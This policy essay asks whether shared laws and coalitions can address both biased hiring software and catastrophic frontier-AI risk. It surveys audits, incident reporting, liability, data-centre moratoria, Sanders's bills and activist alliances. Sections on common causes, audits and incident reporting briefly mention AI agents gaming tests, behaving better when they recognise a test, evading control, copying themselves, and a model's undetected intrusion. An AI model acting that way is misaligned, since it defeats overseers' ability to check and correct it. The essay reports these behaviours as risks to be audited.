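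## Can the same rules and alliances deal with both kinds of harm?

One law can deal with both kinds of harm, but usually only if it sets separate duties for each. Checking hiring software for bias is different work from checking whether a frontier model could attack a power grid, even if the same law requires both. Campaigners have combined the two causes more easily than legislators have, although their best-known joint programme never mentions discrimination.

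### Common causes

Brauner and Chan think fixing AI's current problems would help prevent a later catastrophe, because the two share causes. Nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. Competition also pushes companies to release systems without enough testing, and few people hold them to account afterwards.

One of their examples is an algorithm that chose American patients for extra care. Its designers wanted it to find the patients with the greatest need, but had it predict the cost of each patient's care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. An AI agent that learns to score well on a test without doing the task has a similar fault, because its designers rewarded something easy to measure instead of what they wanted.

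The remedies can still be very different. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the algorithm's bias in 2019 and reduced it by 84% by having the algorithm predict illness as well as cost. They could do this because the medical records already contained a better measure of need. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a frontier model would still obey people once it could escape their control. Methods of holding companies accountable carry over better, since officials who learn to get documents from a hiring-software company can use the same skills on a frontier developer.

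Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that separating near-term from long-term concerns was a mistake, partly because early rules constrain later choices. Bristow and colleagues think both camps share a version of this worry, because design flaws become harder to reverse once people have built on them.

If a court decides that hiring software is a trade secret that outsiders may not examine, a frontier developer could later cite that decision to keep inspectors away from a dangerous model. Early rules on frontier AI can also make it harder to deal with present harms. If the first federal law counts only deaths and property damage, its regulator will hire people who understand those, and adding discrimination later will take another political fight. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's point therefore gives both camps reason to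 care about the first law and to fight over what it covers.

### Outside audits

An outsider audits a hiring tool by comparing how often it passes people from different groups. Suppose it passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning threshold. The auditor then looks for a job-related reason for the gap, and if there isn't one, the employer can change the tool or stop using it.

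Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring yearly audits of this kind. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published one. The law lets employers judge whether their software influences decisions enough to need an audit, so some of the other 373 may have been obeying it.

An auditor of a frontier model might ask it to break into a practice network, try to get past its safeguards, and check whether the company would notice if it misbehaved. Auditors have few past disasters to count, and a clean result can't rule out rare failures. If a model does nothing forbidden in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble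 real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

Brauner and Chan want independent auditors to look for both kinds of problem. They note that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and could catch an AI that evades human control or copies itself. Auditors for either purpose need access to the system and the company's records, and their future work should not depend on the company's goodwill. Campaigners could demand these conditions together, but would still need to specify what each auditor looks for.

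### Incident reporting

Incident reporting suits frontier models better than hiring tools. If an agent breaks into another company's network, its developer can tell a regulator, who can warn other developers about the same weakness. California's frontier law, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a company can only report incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic took seven months to find an intrusion by one of its models.

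A biased hiring tool rarely causes an obvious incident, because neither the rejected applicant nor the employer is likely to notice the bias. A regulator could learn more from looking for patterns across many complaints, or from making employers report each group's pass rates every year, than from incident reports.

One law can cover both kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But for hiring software, the duty to report these incidents depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has delayed.

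### Developer liability

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to test hiring software before selling it. In July 2024 Judge Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of its customers, who had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. In an ordinary disparate-impact case, if the plaintiffs show an unequal effect, the defendant must show that the job requires the practice. Even then, the plaintiffs can win if a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. But few people will sue unless they know that software scored them.

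The threat of a lawsuit could also make frontier developers more careful about break-ins and other accidents they can afford to pay for. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has and nobody could sue after an extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would save money by skipping a $5 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent expected damage worth 20 times its cost.

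Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would let courts punish dangerous behaviour while the company can still pay. It works only if a smaller accident happens first, so governments that fear a sudden catastrophe have more reason to require approval before release.

### Limits on data centres

A pause on building data centres would do almost nothing about a biased hiring tool, which may run on an ordinary office computer. The pause would spare nearby residents extra strain on their electricity and water supplies. It would probably slow frontier AI, because training and running the most capable models takes enormous computing power. But companies could still use existing data centres, build in other countries or find methods that need less computing. A pause could therefore give researchers more time for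 safety work, but it wouldn't make any existing model safer.

### Where the aims conflict

Laws that apply only above a threshold of computing power don't cover small systems that discriminate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer trains a simple hiring formula on a million old applications, with 1,000 pieces of information in each. If the training algorithm uses four operations on each piece and goes through the records 100 times, it takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. The threshold is about 250 trillion times higher. A threshold low enough to cover this formula would also cover a vast number of harmless programs.

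Legislators can instead define such systems by what people use them for, as the EU and Colorado did. A law can use both tests, but a conflict arises when legislators have the votes for only one.

Open models cause a more direct conflict. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it, so a ban on publishing the most capable models might prevent some serious misuse. But the ban would also leave those models with a few companies, which could decide who was allowed to study them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, for instance, tested six models for bias, and the tests needed no permission because anyone can download those models.

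A ban limited to the most dangerous models would probably have spared most of those six, and governments could give independent researchers a legal right to test the others. Such testing would restore some outside scrutiny but not competition. Not all present harms count against restrictions, because people also use open image models to make sexual deepfakes.

Governments are also short of technical staff, partly because AI companies pay much more. An agency with 20 AI experts that assigned three to each of five frontier developers would have five left for all the employers, banks and benefit offices in the country. British ministers faced a similar choice over money and gave far more to the study of severe risks than to existing regulators.

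The two kinds of work need some different people, however. A discrimination case mainly needs lawyers, statisticians and investigators, who would be little help in testing whether a model could design a pathogen. If legislators funded both kinds of work from separate budgets, the two would compete less. Brauner and Chan also want much more public money for research outside the industry, partly because companies may cut their own safety research when business is bad.

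### Sanders's bills

Senator Bernie Sanders has put his demands about data centres and superintelligence into separate bills, but uses the fear of extinction to argue for both. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data centres from being built or expanded. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The findings in his office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* open with warnings from technology executives, including Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon". NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race" at the press conference.

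Many of the bill's demands nevertheless concern present harms. The pause would end only after Congress had passed laws to make AI products safe, and Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction* explains that "safe" includes civil rights, privacy and public health. Congress would also have to make companies share the wealth that AI creates. A rejected job applicant might benefit from these laws, though not from the pause itself. Sanders used a warning about extinction to support protections against present harms, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

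The bill has had little success. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office listed nine cosponsors for the House version, all Democrats. Daly, who covered the announcement for the Associated Press, thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

Opposition to data centres, based on local complaints, has gone further. In June, *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) reported that New York had passed a statewide moratorium and that the movement was winning in both Democratic and Republican areas. On 17 November, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) attributes the wider backlash to energy costs and the environment, which had been a major issue in the midterms.

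The bill on superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September, is much narrower. It would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with warning signs such as an ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review companies' plans before they developed advanced systems and approve the systems before release. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

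Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so hiring software could presumably stay in use. The new department might regulate such software later, but the bill's main provisions concern advanced systems. In June, Sanders introduced another bill that would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock and put the proceeds in a public fund. His programme therefore still includes demands about present harms, but Congress could pass the superintelligence ban without acting on them.

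Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), they included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted a "more measured approach". Casar said others, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

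### The Pro-Human Assembly

Eight days before unveiling the ban, Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist and former Trump adviser. The Future of Life Institute had organised the event, the Pro-Human Assembly. Those due to attend included religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026). *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

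The speakers agreed on the need for human control but not on how to get it. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to consider a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. But the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from electricity costs caused by data centres, so leaders who rejected a slowdown could still act on a present harm that annoyed voters.

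The Assembly grew out of a declaration that the institute's allies had written in New Orleans that January. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. One repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which was all the institute had asked for in a short statement in October 2025, but many of the others concern present harms. Companies would have to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts, label realistic AI-generated content and give people control over their personal data. Developers and the businesses that use their systems would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. People would be able to find out why a system caused harm and who was responsible.

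So the institute's programme became broader as the alliance grew. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, endorsed the programme alongside Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced, is among the 42 organisations whose logos appear on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

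But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, electricity, data centres or the people who label data. The principles on liability and on explaining failures might help someone rejected by a biased tool, but only if the law counted the rejection as a harm. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition by the campaign group Ekō, cites rising energy bills as a concern, but the document it asks people to sign does not mention them.

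These gaps most likely exist because the alliance needed both conservatives and progressives, who can agree on protecting children from chatbots much more easily than on race and hiring. Most American states have likewise passed laws on deepfakes but not on biased hiring software. If this explanation is right, the alliance left out discrimination because it needed agreement across party lines, although the institute sought that agreement partly to stop superintelligence.

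The declaration also leaves some conflicts between its supporters unresolved. It opposes both AI monopolies and a race to superintelligence but doesn't mention open models. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the declaration but not Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

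Neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute is among the 42 organisations, though the organisers may not have asked them to join. But people who think superintelligence is a fantasy would have reason to stay out of an alliance that wants to ban it, even if they agree with its principles on privacy. Phillips notes that many on the left would rather organise against data centres, surveillance and bad working conditions without accepting the predictions of catastrophe.

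### The October walkouts

The walkouts to "freeze AI" on 20 October brought some of those causes together. Their organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only that August. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, National Nurses United and Public Citizen. Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which campaign against the development of superintelligence, are also on the list.

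Irreplaceable recruited people for the walkouts partly with insiders' warnings. Its walkout page quotes Hubinger, Coxon, Amodei and Altman on the dangers of AI, and none of the quotations is about electricity or jobs. Yet protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". That protest drew only about two dozen people, though activists in 50 cities and campuses took part in the walkouts. In Boston, students planned to demand a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

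A freeze on development would leave existing systems running, including any hiring software that already discriminates. In its wider programme, Irreplaceable wants ordinary people to have a say in how and where AI gets used and a share in the economic benefits, and it wants a slowdown to prevent systems that pose existential risks. A say in how AI gets used could cover hiring, but the group has not specified the rules it would require.

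Joint campaigns on technology have often struggled to last. In *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, Reisman (2026) describes earlier efforts as mostly isolated from one another and short of resources. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded a separate Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organisations, which launched shortly before the midterms. Its goal of "safe, democratized, and fair" AI is broad enough to include both kinds of harm but commits its members to very little.

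Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets 2027 as the year for labour, consumer, child-safety and climate groups to agree on a shared federal agenda, and 2030 as the deadline for binding rules. Concerns about discrimination may fare better in those talks than they did in New Orleans, because Irreplaceable has no conservative groups whose support it must keep, and its partners include Make the Road States and 18 Million Rising, which organise in immigrant and Asian American communities.
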